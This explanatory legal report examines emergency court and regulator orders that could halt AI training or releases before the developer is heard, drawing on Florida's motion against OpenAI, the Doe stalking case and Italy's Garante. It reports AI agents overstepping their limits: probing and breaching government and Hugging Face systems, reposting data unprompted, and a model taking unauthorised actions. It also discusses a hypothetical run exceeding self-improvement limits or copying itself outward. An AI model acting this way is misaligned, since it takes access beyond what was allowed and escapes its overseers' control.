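# Emergency orders to halt AI work before the developer is heard

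## What it means to order a halt before the developer is heard

Courts can order a party to stop doing something while a lawsuit about it is under way. They normally hear both sides first, but in urgent cases many legal systems let a judge act after hearing only one, provided the other side gets a hearing soon afterwards. *Federal Ex Parte Temporary Relief*, by Dorr and Traphagen, traces this kind of temporary relief to twelfth-century England. A statute kept it out of the US federal courts for nearly a century after they were created. Much later, intellectual property owners rediscovered it as a way to stop counterfeiters.

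In AI cases, the same power would let a judge stop a training run, a product release or a group of AI agents before hearing from the company responsible. Florida's attorney general has already asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026).

Even a fast hearing usually takes days to arrange, because the lawyers need evidence and engineers who can explain it, but some of the feared harms could take only hours. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the time it takes to transfer them, and a court cannot later recover every copy. The same is true once the weights are published for download. The timescale is much less certain for a training run, which may go on for weeks. The case for urgency then depends on something irreversible happening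 in the next day or two.

### The basic terms

The *applicant* is the party that asks for the order, and the *respondent* is the party it would bind, which here is the AI developer or, before an international court, a state. A *halt* is an order to stop a named AI activity, such as a training run, a release or the operation of agents. An *order without notice*, or *ex parte order* (Latin for "from one party"), is one that a judge or arbitrator makes before anyone has told the respondent about the application or heard its answer.

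US federal courts can issue two kinds of urgent order under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (reprinted in Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). A *temporary restraining order* (TRO) is a short order that keeps things as they are until a hearing. A court may issue one with or without notice, so a TRO against an AI company may or may not be an ex parte order. A TRO issued without notice lasts at most 14 days, unless the court extends it for good cause or the respondent agrees to a longer period. A *preliminary injunction* lasts until the court decides the case, and the court may grant one only after the respondent has had notice and the court has heard both sides.

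To get either, the applicant has to show *irreparable harm*, which is harm that a later judgment or payment could not repair. An applicant who appears before the judge without the respondent also has a *duty of candour*, which requires it to disclose the facts and arguments that help the absent side. The applicant will often have to give *security*, a bond or promise to cover the respondent's loss if the order proves wrong. Soon after making an order without notice, the court holds a *return hearing*, where it hears the respondent and then confirms, changes or ends the order. Rule 65 requires this hearing "at the earliest possible time". A respondent who does not want to wait can give the applicant two days' notice, or less if the court allows, and ask the court to lift the order.

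### Four situations that look alike

News of an urgent order against an AI company does not show how much of a hearing the company got. The company may have had no notice, a few hours' notice, notice it chose to ignore, or a full hearing on a fast timetable.

Lawyers relatively seldom ask for an order with no notice at all. *Mission Power Engineering Co. v. Continental Casualty Co* (Edwards, 1995), a ruling by a federal magistrate judge in California, calls this the "pure" form of the ex parte motion and gives two examples. A load of tomatoes will spoil unless someone moves it immediately, so there is no time for a hearing. With a yacht, there may be plenty of time, but the owner will sail it away once warned. A developer that could copy its weights to a data centre abroad, or wipe its logs, is in the position of the yacht owner. *In Re Intermagnetics America, Inc* (Rymer, 1989), an earlier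 ruling from the same court, also lists flight, hidden assets and destroyed evidence among the few proper reasons for giving no notice.

The Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Jamaica and some other countries, set nearly the same limit. A Jamaican company had known for weeks that its bank would close its accounts on 14 January 2008. Three days before that date, it went to a judge without telling the bank and got an injunction. Hoffmann (2009), in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd*, saw no reason why the bank had not been told. Hoffmann held that a court should hear an application without notice only if notice would let the respondent defeat the purpose of the order, or if there is literally no time to give any. Hoffmann expected the second case to be rare, because any notice is better than none and an applicant with no time for formal papers can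 usually make a telephone call.

A court can act very quickly when it accepts that there is no time to hear the other side. In *Emery Air Freight Corporation v. Local Union 295*, a 1971 labour dispute, a US federal judge signed a restraining order at 10:30 at night without notice or a hearing. The union received it the next day, a Friday, and by that evening had obtained its own order calling the employer back to court on Monday.

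In California, "ex parte" usually means on short notice rather than without notice. Raphael (2015), drawing on experience as a Los Angeles judge, wrote in *Ex parte applications in personal injury court* that the term "is not an accurate name" for these applications. The other side gets notice, often opposes the application and frequently appears. Speed sets the procedure apart. An ordinary California motion needs at least 16 court days' notice, while an ex parte applicant only has to notify the other parties by 10:00 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, under the California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.1203. Time of notice to other parties* (2025). The Sacramento Superior Court instructs applicants to call every other party, or its lawyer, by that hour. A companion provision, the California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.1206. Service of papers* (2026), forbids a hearing until the parties who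 appear have served their papers on each other. Both rules allow for exceptional circumstances.

A headline about an "ex parte" order against an AI company may therefore describe a case in which the company was heard, as in *Doe v. OpenAI*. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application* (2026), a woman asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI cut off a user whom she accused of stalking her. Her lawyers emailed OpenAI's lawyers four days before the hearing, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that they would appear. OpenAI argued at the April hearing, and the court granted a TRO on 13 April, to last until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The court did not hear from the user, who was not a party to the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*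 (2026) expresses concern about this. A halt to a widely used model would raise the same problem for many more people, since its customers would not be in court either.

Short notice is still a poor substitute for a proper hearing. Edwards called such "hybrid" motions "inherently unfair", because the applicant may have prepared for weeks while the opponent has perhaps a day or two. Rymer thought them nearly as bad as applications with no notice. Both judges were complaining about lawyers who used the procedure for routine disputes over documents and deadlines. Their objections are weaker when the realistic alternative is an order that the respondent learns of only afterwards. Even a ten-minute phone call might let a developer point out that the log in question belongs to a different run.

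A respondent may also get notice and stay away. The judge again hears only one side, and the evidence is as thin as it would be without notice, but the respondent has much less reason to complain. A respondent whom the applicant tried and failed to reach falls somewhere in between. California's rules distinguish these cases by requiring the applicant to file a declaration. Under *Chapter 11 · Law and Motion*, the applicant must state what notice it gave, that it tried in good faith but could not inform the other side, or why it should not have to. Because of the last option, orders made without any attempt at notice remain possible in California. The declaration is therefore a much better guide than the label "ex parte" to whether the respondent had a chance to be heard.

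Finally, a court can hear from both sides on a very short timetable. On 29 July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court for a TRO against a Minnesota law on apps that make fake nude images, three days before the law was to take effect. The state filed its opposition, and the judge refused the request the day before the law was due to take effect, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, as quoted on Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page. The AI company was the applicant in that case, and the court reached a contested ruling in two days, though the judge found the request easy to refuse. A dispute over what a training run is doing would need more evidence.

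### What the absent side would have supplied

Mosk (1975), writing for the California Supreme Court in *United Farm Workers of America v. Superior Court*, shows why it matters which of these situations a judge is in. A fruit company had obtained a restraining order limiting pickets at its orchards, based on its complaint and three one-page affidavits. The union first heard about it when the signed order arrived. Mosk found two defects typical of proceedings where the judge hears only one side. First, the judge gets too few facts and too little law, and even the applicant's own case tends to be thin because the applicant does not expect anyone to challenge it. Second, the order can easily be too broad because only the party that wants the restriction helps word it.

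Orders to halt AI work can have both defects. A page of logs can look damning until an engineer explains it, and an order to "stop training" might shut down a dozen unrelated jobs on the same cluster.

The company argued that its apple crop, worth more than $500,000, could be lost within days or weeks, and that a prompt hearing afterwards would cure any unfairness. Mosk replied that if the order was wrong, the same few days or weeks of delay in correcting it could destroy the economic force of the picketing. The court held that an applicant for an order affecting free speech must give notice or at least make a reasonable, good-faith effort to do so. Mosk's point about delay also applies outside free-speech cases, because a developer that loses days in a race to release a model may not get them back at the return hearing.

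### Who can give the order, and how fast

A national court is the obvious place to seek an emergency order, but private arbitrators can also issue one. Companies often agree by contract to take their disputes to arbitration, but a full tribunal can take weeks or months to set up. The main arbitral institutions therefore offer an *emergency arbitrator*, a private decision-maker whom the institution appoints within about a day or two to rule on urgent requests. In Stockholm, SCC Arbitration Institute's *Emergency arbitrator* gives the limits as 24 hours for the appointment and five days for the decision. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris aims to appoint within two days and allows 15 more for the order, according to A&O Shearman's *ICC 2026 Rules*.

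Since 1 June 2026, an ICC emergency arbitrator has been able to make a *preliminary order*, which directs a party not to defeat the purpose of a pending request for urgent relief. Without such an order, the respondent could act as it likes for fifteen days while the request is pending. The arbitrator may make the order without notifying the other parties, but must then immediately give them a reasonable opportunity to present their case (ICC, 2026). Among the other major institutions, only Singapore's arbitration centre had allowed this before. A&O Shearman warn that national courts may decline to enforce such orders.

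International courts decide disputes between states. Their interim orders are called *provisional measures*. A halt ordered this way would bind a state, which would then have to stop the developer.

| Decision-maker | Whom it can bind | Urgent order | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National court | The parties, their staff, and others who knowingly act with them | TRO, then preliminary injunction (US names) | Hours, if the court accepts an application without notice; about one court day on short notice in California; weeks for an ordinary motion |
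| Emergency arbitrator | Parties to an arbitration agreement | Emergency decision; in some institutions a preliminary order first | Stockholm: up to 24 hours to appoint, then 5 days. ICC: about 2 days to appoint, then up to 15 days |
| International court | States that have accepted its jurisdiction | Provisional measures | Usually weeks, with both states heard first |

### An invented case

Suppose an inspectorate that checks whether AI developers keep to agreed limits receives an extract from a developer's logs at 02:00 on a Saturday. In the extract, a training run on 100,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips) appears to have crossed an agreed limit on automated self-improvement, which is the use of AI systems to improve themselves or their successors with little human direction. The inspectorate thinks there is a 10% chance that the allegation is true. A hearing with both sides could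 take place in 48 hours.

An order without notice would therefore matter for at most two days, because a judge will have heard the developer by then. This run uses 4.8 million accelerator-hours in two days. The inspectorate itself estimates that nine in ten such alarms would be false, and in those cases the order would halt a run that had broken no limit.

The usual timetables are too slow for this case. In California, the deadline for notice of a Monday appearance passed at 10:00 on Friday, sixteen hours before the extract arrived, so without an exception the first ordinary ex parte hearing would be on Tuesday. A Stockholm emergency arbitrator could meet the time limits and still not rule until the following Friday. To get a halt before Monday, the inspectorate needs a judge who will act over the weekend, and it has to decide whether to call the developer first.

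Suppose the inspectorate rings the developer at 02:15 and a judge takes a conference call at 05:00. The allegation is probably false, in which case ringing does the inspectorate almost no harm and the developer may be able to clear the matter up within a few hours. But if it is true, a developer acting in bad faith has nearly three hours before the conference call to copy the weights or alter the logs. Under Hoffmann's test, urgency alone would hardly excuse failing to warn the developer, because there is time to telephone. The inspectorate would have to show why this developer was likely to defeat the order if warned, and a log extract with a one-in-ten chance of being right is not enough by itself to show that.

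## Urgent orders already sought or made against AI companies

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a court stopping the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), with or without hearing the developer first. Florida and a group of nonprofits have each asked a court for something close to this, and neither is known to have received a ruling. The urgent orders that courts have made are much narrower and concern one user's account, two product names and one engineer's new job.

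The closest precedent for halting AI work before hearing the developer comes from a regulator, Italy's data protection authority. Between 2023 and 2025 it issued three orders with immediate effect against chatbot companies, two of them before the company had a chance to respond. The orders restricted services in Italy but did not restrict training elsewhere.

### Florida's request to stop new OpenAI models

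Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the state circuit court in Highlands County, named Altman and five OpenAI entities. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, describe it as a consumer protection case. Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI had designed and marketed ChatGPT negligently, misrepresented its safety, failed to warn Floridians of its dangers and created a public nuisance by releasing it in the state.

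The defendants then moved the case to federal court, and a federal judge sent it back. The judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on 10 September, more than three months after Florida sued.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, the company would have to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also have to stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is. The motion also covers how the chatbot talks to users, including its use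 of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

Of the requests, only the ban on new models would halt development, and it fits the lawsuit least well. The claims are mostly about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT and sold it to people in Florida. A judge could accept all of them and order changes to the product without restricting a training run in another state. An order requiring "independent guardrails" would also be hard to obey as it stands, because an engineer would need to know which runs it covers and who decides whether a guardrail is independent enough.

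Uthmeier's evidence is a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents went beyond what anyone had asked. The best known is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The motion also cites attempted hacks of US government websites, an attack on the RubyGems coding service and access to an Australian health department site. It relies partly on a then two-day-old news report about tens of thousands of security incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

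Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents found developer keys at the Department of Education that give access to government data, but gathered only public information. In the case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents reposted freely available information elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, which OpenAI has not confirmed. These reports are decent evidence that OpenAI does not fully control its agents, but much weaker evidence that continued training would cause irreparable harm before a judge could hear both sides.

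Uthmeier also argues that the respondent has already agreed to be restrained, which few applicants can argue. He cites Altman's call for AI development to slow down and writes in the motion, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In response to Walker and Lotz, OpenAI said it wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That distinction is reasonable, because a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still object to stopping alone while its competitors continue. Altman's statements probably help Florida show that the danger is serious, but they are not consent to this order.

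Florida filed its motion against OpenAI openly, in a case that was already four months old. Uthmeier announced it in a video, and OpenAI issued a statement the same day. Axios first called the request an "emergency" injunction, then corrected this to "temporary". A temporary injunction in Florida is normally equivalent to a federal preliminary injunction, although the state's rules also allow one without notice in narrow circumstances.

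The motion was still pending on 12 November, 45 days after Uthmeier filed it. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists its status as "under deliberation". The case is therefore not an example of a fast halt, and it does not show whether a court would consider a halt to development lawful.

### Developers paused training on their own

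OpenAI stopped training its latest models before Florida filed its motion, so the motion cannot have caused the pause. On Friday 25 September the company disclosed that it was reviewing the incidents on government websites, and it announced the pause within hours, as Condon reported. Florida filed the following Monday.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, after one in July that followed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the company's disclosure to the beginning of September.

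These pauses show that a large developer can stop a frontier training run quickly when it wants to, which undercuts any claim that a short halt is technically impossible. They reveal little about how much an emergency order would harm a developer, because each company chose when to pause and which work to stop.

A voluntary pause also makes an urgent order harder to get, because the judge will ask what is left to stop. Florida's best reply is that OpenAI can restart whenever it likes. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision to OpenAI. US courts generally do not treat a case as over merely because the defendant has stopped the conduct for now. But an applicant seeking an immediate halt would still need some sign that the company is about to resume training.

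### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The headline of Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks.

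Suing five companies together partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. The suit leaves out Chinese developers and all other American ones, so a company could still argue that it was losing ground to rivals the court's order did not cover.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the recursive self-improvement of AI systems and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

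A practice is "unlawful" under this statute only if it breaks some other law. The inspectorate in the invented case could at least point to a limit the developer had agreed to, but the nonprofits have to find an existing legal rule that training a model violates, or persuade the court that the training is "unfair", which is a vaguer test. They also have to show that they themselves have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that staff time spent responding to a threat to an organisation's mission can count. The companies are still likely to contest the point, and a judge who doubts that the nonprofits can sue will be reluctant to stop five companies.

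As in Florida, much of the evidence comes from the companies. The complaint quotes executives' warnings that their technology could cause a catastrophe. These warnings are good evidence that the possible harm is grave, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of its own product when a judge may later read what it said. But executives have been giving such warnings for years, so they do little to show that anything will happen this week, and a judge may well ask why the matter has become urgent now.

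Bot Mutiny reported on 13 November that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. A complaint does not halt any work by itself. To get an order before trial, the nonprofits would have to file a separate motion for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction and support it with evidence.

### Other requests from individuals

Private individuals have also made emergency requests. In 2025 Sumi Kim, a plaintiff in Virginia, filed an "emergency motion" for a temporary restraining order (TRO) in a suit against nine defendants, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and two universities. Despite the emergency label, the companies put their side to the judge in writing. OpenAI filed an opposition that also relied on arguments other defendants had already submitted.

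In Vermont, a man named Brunell asked for a temporary restraining order to prevent software updates that he believed would end the existence of four entities, which he described as autonomous presences. The court's opinion, published by the Vermont Judiciary, starts from the rule that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy that courts do not routinely grant unless the right to it is clear. The request is unusual, but it shows that safety regulators will not be the only people who ask courts to halt a release. If courts made such orders easy to get, they would also have to deal with users who want to keep an old model.

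### Orders over an account, a name and a job

Courts have moved faster where the applicant asked for less. *Doe v. OpenAI*, the stalking case, went from lawsuit to TRO in four days.

A criminal court had ordered the alleged stalker's release on 8 April 2026, and Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers the same day. They sued on 9 April and gave notice of the application before 10:00 that morning. Later that day, OpenAI's lawyers said the company would suspend the account "pending a full review" and take some steps to stop the man from opening new ones. The order of 13 April kept the account blocked. By giving notice, Doe had therefore obtained most of the practical protection within hours, days before a judge considered the matter.

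Doe still wanted an order, and her lawyers, Edelson PC, explained why a promise was not enough. By their account, OpenAI's own safety systems had flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and OpenAI had deactivated his account. It rejected his appeal after what it called a careful review, then restored the account the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. In November Doe reported him by name, and OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see. That history is a good reason to want a suspension that the company cannot lift by itself. The same would apply to a developer that had paused a training run, resumed it too early and now offered to pause again.

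Besides a suspension, Doe wanted OpenAI to tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT, warn other possible victims and the police, and hand over his chat logs. Her lawyers argued that OpenAI could do all of it "without cost". That is debatable for the chat logs, where another person's privacy is at stake, but blocking one account burdens OpenAI very little. This helps an applicant a great deal in California, where the more clearly the balance of harm favours the applicant, the less the applicant has to show about the likely result at trial. An applicant who wants to stop a frontier training run would need to show a stronger case, because the order would burden the developer far more.

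Doe's claims included one under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute the nonprofits rely on. But her lawyers based the urgent application on negligence alone, so her success gives the nonprofits little support.

Two trademark disputes have also produced urgent orders against OpenAI. In one, Baron App, which runs the personalised video service Cameo, sued in October 2025 because OpenAI had called a feature of its Sora video generator "cameo". Baron App won a temporary restraining order in November. On 14 February 2026, Judge Eumi Lee granted a preliminary injunction that bars OpenAI from using that name, or a confusingly similar one, for anything within Sora while the lawsuit continues, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could keep Sora itself online.

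In the other dispute, the audio hardware company IYO sued in June 2025 over "io", the name of the hardware business OpenAI was buying from the designer Jony Ive. The defendants opposed IYO's request for a TRO against the use of the name, but a federal judge in San Francisco granted it 11 days after the suit began. OpenAI took down web pages about the deal. A federal appeals court upheld the order that December.

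Trademark law suits quick orders because the judge can compare two names without an engineer's help, and anyone can see afterwards whether the company has complied. For an order to stop training, the judge would need an expert to explain what the run is doing, and the applicant would need some access to the developer's systems to check whether it had stopped.

One order did restrict AI development work, but only one person's. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok chatbot before leaving for OpenAI. Within about a week a federal judge issued a TRO barring Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The facts resemble the weight-theft scenario, but OpenAI was not a party to the case, and the order did not restrict the company's own work.

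### Why courts refused

The clearest refusal came in *xAI v. Ellison*, where xAI challenged Minnesota's law on fake nude images and failed mainly because it had delayed suing. In that case the AI company sought the order, but delay also counts against anyone seeking an order to stop an AI company.

Florida is open to the objection that it waited too long to claim urgency. Uthmeier sued on 1 June and did not ask for the injunction until 28 September, almost four months later. He can answer that the dispute over which court should hear the case took up much of that time, and that several of the incidents in the motion came to light only in September. The second answer is better, because new events can make an old dispute urgent. But it does not help with the parts of the motion about children's data and the chatbot's manner, which concern practices the state already knew about in June.

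A court also refused urgent relief to Alexi, a legal AI company, in its dispute with the legal data provider Fastcase, because the harm Alexi feared was too speculative. Applicants who want to stop a training run have an even harder time showing that the harm is more than speculative, because the worst harms they fear have never happened.

### Italy's immediate orders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a national data protection authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data without going to court. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used this power against three chatbot companies. In urgent cases its president can sign an order alone. The order lapses unless the full board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must be held within 30 days. The board's review is a second look at the decision, but it is done by the same authority, and the company has no right to be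 heard at the meeting.

On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Replika had no effective age check, and the Garante relied partly on tests by journalists in which the chatbot gave sexual replies to users who presented themselves as minors. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done in response. In June the Garante suspended the order on conditions, and in April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million.

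The order against ChatGPT followed on 30 March 2023. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, that it told people too little about this, and that it did not check users' ages. A leak of some users' chat titles and payment details ten days earlier had added to the concern. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately after the order.

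OpenAI was heard soon after the order, when its managers held a video call with the Garante on 5 April. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after a four-week block. This is the best real example of an order issued against a leading AI developer before the developer was heard. It ended in negotiated changes: more information for users, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check.

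The Garante's criticism was partly about training, but its order covered only the data of people in Italy. OpenAI could comply by turning Italian users away, and its models stayed available nearly everywhere else. An order to stop a training run would go much further, because a run cannot be stopped for one country alone, and the delay would affect the developer's customers in every country.

The later litigation shows how long a final answer can take. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, almost three years after the original block. That ruling was about the fine, but even a ruling on the block would have come too late to restore the four weeks of service that OpenAI and its Italian users had lost.

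The Garante questioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, before issuing an order. On 28 January 2025 it gave the two companies behind the chatbot 20 days to explain what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this completely unsatisfactory and, on 30 January, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

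DeepSeek therefore had two days' notice of the Garante's concerns, and used it to deny that the Garante had any power over the company. The exchange improved the Garante's position, because the order could rest on the companies' own reply. But a company that denies a regulator's jurisdiction may also ignore its order, and the Garante has few means of compelling a developer whose staff and servers are in China.

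### The cases compared

The times below run from the lawsuit or application to the decision, except where the table gives another starting point.

| Who asked or acted | What was to stop | Time taken | Was the company heard first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida v. OpenAI, 2026 | New models without independent guardrails; minors' use of ChatGPT | Pending 45 days after the motion | Florida gave notice | No known ruling |
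| Four nonprofits v. five AI companies, 2026 | Development and deployment of new models | Filed 12 November | No response filed by 13 November | No known ruling |
| Doe v. OpenAI, 2026 | One user's access to ChatGPT | 4 days | Yes | TRO |
| Baron App v. OpenAI, 2025–26 | The name "cameo" in Sora | About 3½ months to the preliminary injunction | Yes | TRO, then preliminary injunction |
| IYO v. OpenAI, 2025 | The name "io" | 11 days | Yes | TRO, upheld on appeal |
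| xAI v. Li, 2025 | An engineer's generative AI work at OpenAI | About a week | OpenAI was not a party | TRO |
| xAI v. Ellison, 2026 | Minnesota's law on fake nude images | 2 days | xAI was the applicant; the state was heard | Refused |
| Garante and Replika, 2023 | Processing of Italian users' data | Immediate effect | No | Suspended on conditions in June 2023; €5 million fine in 2025 |
| Garante and ChatGPT, 2023 | Processing of Italian users' data | Immediate effect | No; video call 6 days later | Service back after 4 weeks; later fine annulled |
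| Garante and DeepSeek, 2025 | Processing of Italian users' data | 2 days after the first questions | Briefly, in writing | Immediate order |

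## When the law allows acting first and hearing later

A judge who halts a training run before hearing the developer departs from the basic procedural rule that people get a chance to answer before they lose something important. In the United States, the rule comes from the Constitution's Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking anyone's property without "due process of law", and its Fourteenth Amendment, which places the same limit on the states.

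The due process clauses restrict governments, but they also apply when a private party asks a court to act. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a dispute between two private people, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the help of state officials was enough for due process to apply. AI companies can therefore invoke due process against the four nonprofits suing in San Francisco as well as against Florida's attorney general.

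Hearing people before acting mainly prevents mistakes. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an earlier hearing may stop a wrongful seizure, whereas a later one can only return the goods or award money. A developer with something significant to lose has the same right to be heard however weak its defence, and does not have to show that it would win.

### The argument for an exception

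An applicant who wants to halt AI work without notice needs four premises to hold: the harm is imminent, a warning would defeat the order or come too late, the respondent's loss is only temporary, and a hearing follows.

Imminence means that the harm will probably happen before the court can hear both sides. In *Doehr*, DiGiovanni sued Brian Doehr over a fight and got a judge to put a $75,000 claim on Doehr's house so that he could collect if he won. He never alleged that Doehr was about to sell or mortgage the house. The Court said that such an allegation, if well supported, would have justified postponing the hearing. An applicant who wants to halt a training run needs to identify an equally specific danger. A breach of an agreed limit is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show by itself that waiting a few days for a hearing would be dangerous.

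The need for secrecy is a separate reason to act before a hearing. In *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a shop's claim to household goods it had sold on credit. Under Louisiana law, the shop lost that claim if the buyer passed the goods on to someone else, so notice of a hearing could prompt a dishonest buyer to transfer them first. Notice could similarly prompt an AI developer to send its model weights abroad. An applicant with no reason to expect that has made a case only for a very fast hearing.

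The premise that the loss is temporary is easily overstated. The Court in *Fuentes* held that even a short loss normally requires some kind of hearing first, and refused to draw "bright lines around three-day, 10-day or 50-day deprivations of property". Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so after a halt they can usually restart close to where they stopped. But they still lose the time and whatever they are paying for idle chips, and a company that has to cancel a product launch may lose customers for good.

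The promise of a later hearing limits the loss, but as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Doehr*, a later hearing cannot cure the deprivation that an earlier one might have prevented. It also helps only people who can use it. Fuentes told the Court that small-claims courts in Dade County, Florida, had handled 442 seizures like hers in 1969, and that none of the owners had used the procedure for getting goods back quickly. A leading AI company has lawyers on call and would probably be in court the same day, so the promise of a later hearing better justifies acting first against a developer than against someone whose stove was seized.

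### The three factors, and the run on Saturday morning

US courts decide how much of a hearing someone is due, and when, by weighing three factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk. The third, weighed against the other two, is the government's interest, including the expense and administrative work of providing more procedure.

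Eldridge, a disabled worker, argued that the government should have given him a full hearing with evidence before stopping his benefits. The Court disagreed. He had a real interest in keeping his benefits, but he would get all the back pay if he won. Mistakes were fairly unlikely because the decision depended mostly on routine medical reports. Hearings for everyone in his position would have cost the government a great deal.

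In *Mathews*, Eldridge had a good deal of process before he lost anything. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor, wrote to him with its provisional reasons and invited more evidence, and he replied in writing. Lawyers sometimes cite the case as if it approved acting first and hearing later in general, but a developer that knows nothing about an order made at 05:00 on a Saturday gets much less process than Eldridge did.

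In the invented case, the private interest is two days of a run on 100,000 accelerators. That is a large loss, but the developer can recover from it more easily than a person can from two months without income. Unlike Eldridge, though, the developer gets no automatic back pay, so someone would have to compensate it for the idle time.

The risk of a mistake is very high because the inspectorate itself thinks the allegation is probably false. The extra safeguard, a telephone call to the developer, could reduce that risk a lot.

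As for the government's interest, a telephone hearing costs almost nothing, so the inspectorate cannot object to the expense as the benefits agency did. Its main interest is preventing whatever the run might do before Monday. Even a 10% chance that the system would copy itself to outside computers during those two days makes that interest very strong. If the worst outcome is a somewhat more capable model on the developer's own servers, the inspectorate can probably wait.

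On balance, the three factors support a hearing within hours but give little support to one that leaves the developer out. They do support leaving the developer out if the inspectorate asks the judge only to forbid deleting logs or moving the weights. Such an order burdens an honest developer very little, and advance warning could defeat it completely. It also resembles a search warrant, which judges issue without notice because a suspect could destroy the evidence. The Court in *Fuentes* was careful not to extend its ruling to search warrants.

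*Mathews* concerned a government acting on its own behalf. In *Doehr*, the Court adapted the test for cases in which a private party asks a court for help, so that the judge gives most weight to that party's interest instead of the government's. This could hurt the four nonprofits, because the danger they describe is to everyone and their own stake in any particular training run is small.

### What separated the valid seizures from the invalid ones

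The Supreme Court worked out many of the rules for acting before a hearing in four disputes about debts and damages. These cases matter for AI because in each one the Court compared a particular set of safeguards with a particular kind of evidence.

Fuentes had bought a stove and a stereo from Firestone on instalments. They disagreed about servicing of the stove, and Firestone claimed that Fuentes had refused to make her remaining payments. It obtained an order from a court clerk, and a deputy sheriff took both items. Florida law required Firestone to post a bond and claim that it was entitled to the goods, but nobody checked whether the claim was true. Pennsylvania had a similar law, under which the owner might have to start a lawsuit to get a hearing. The Court struck down both laws by four votes to three, noting that a bond tests "no more than the strength of the applicant's own belief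 in his rights". This matters for AI cases because applicants may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still be wrong about a particular run.

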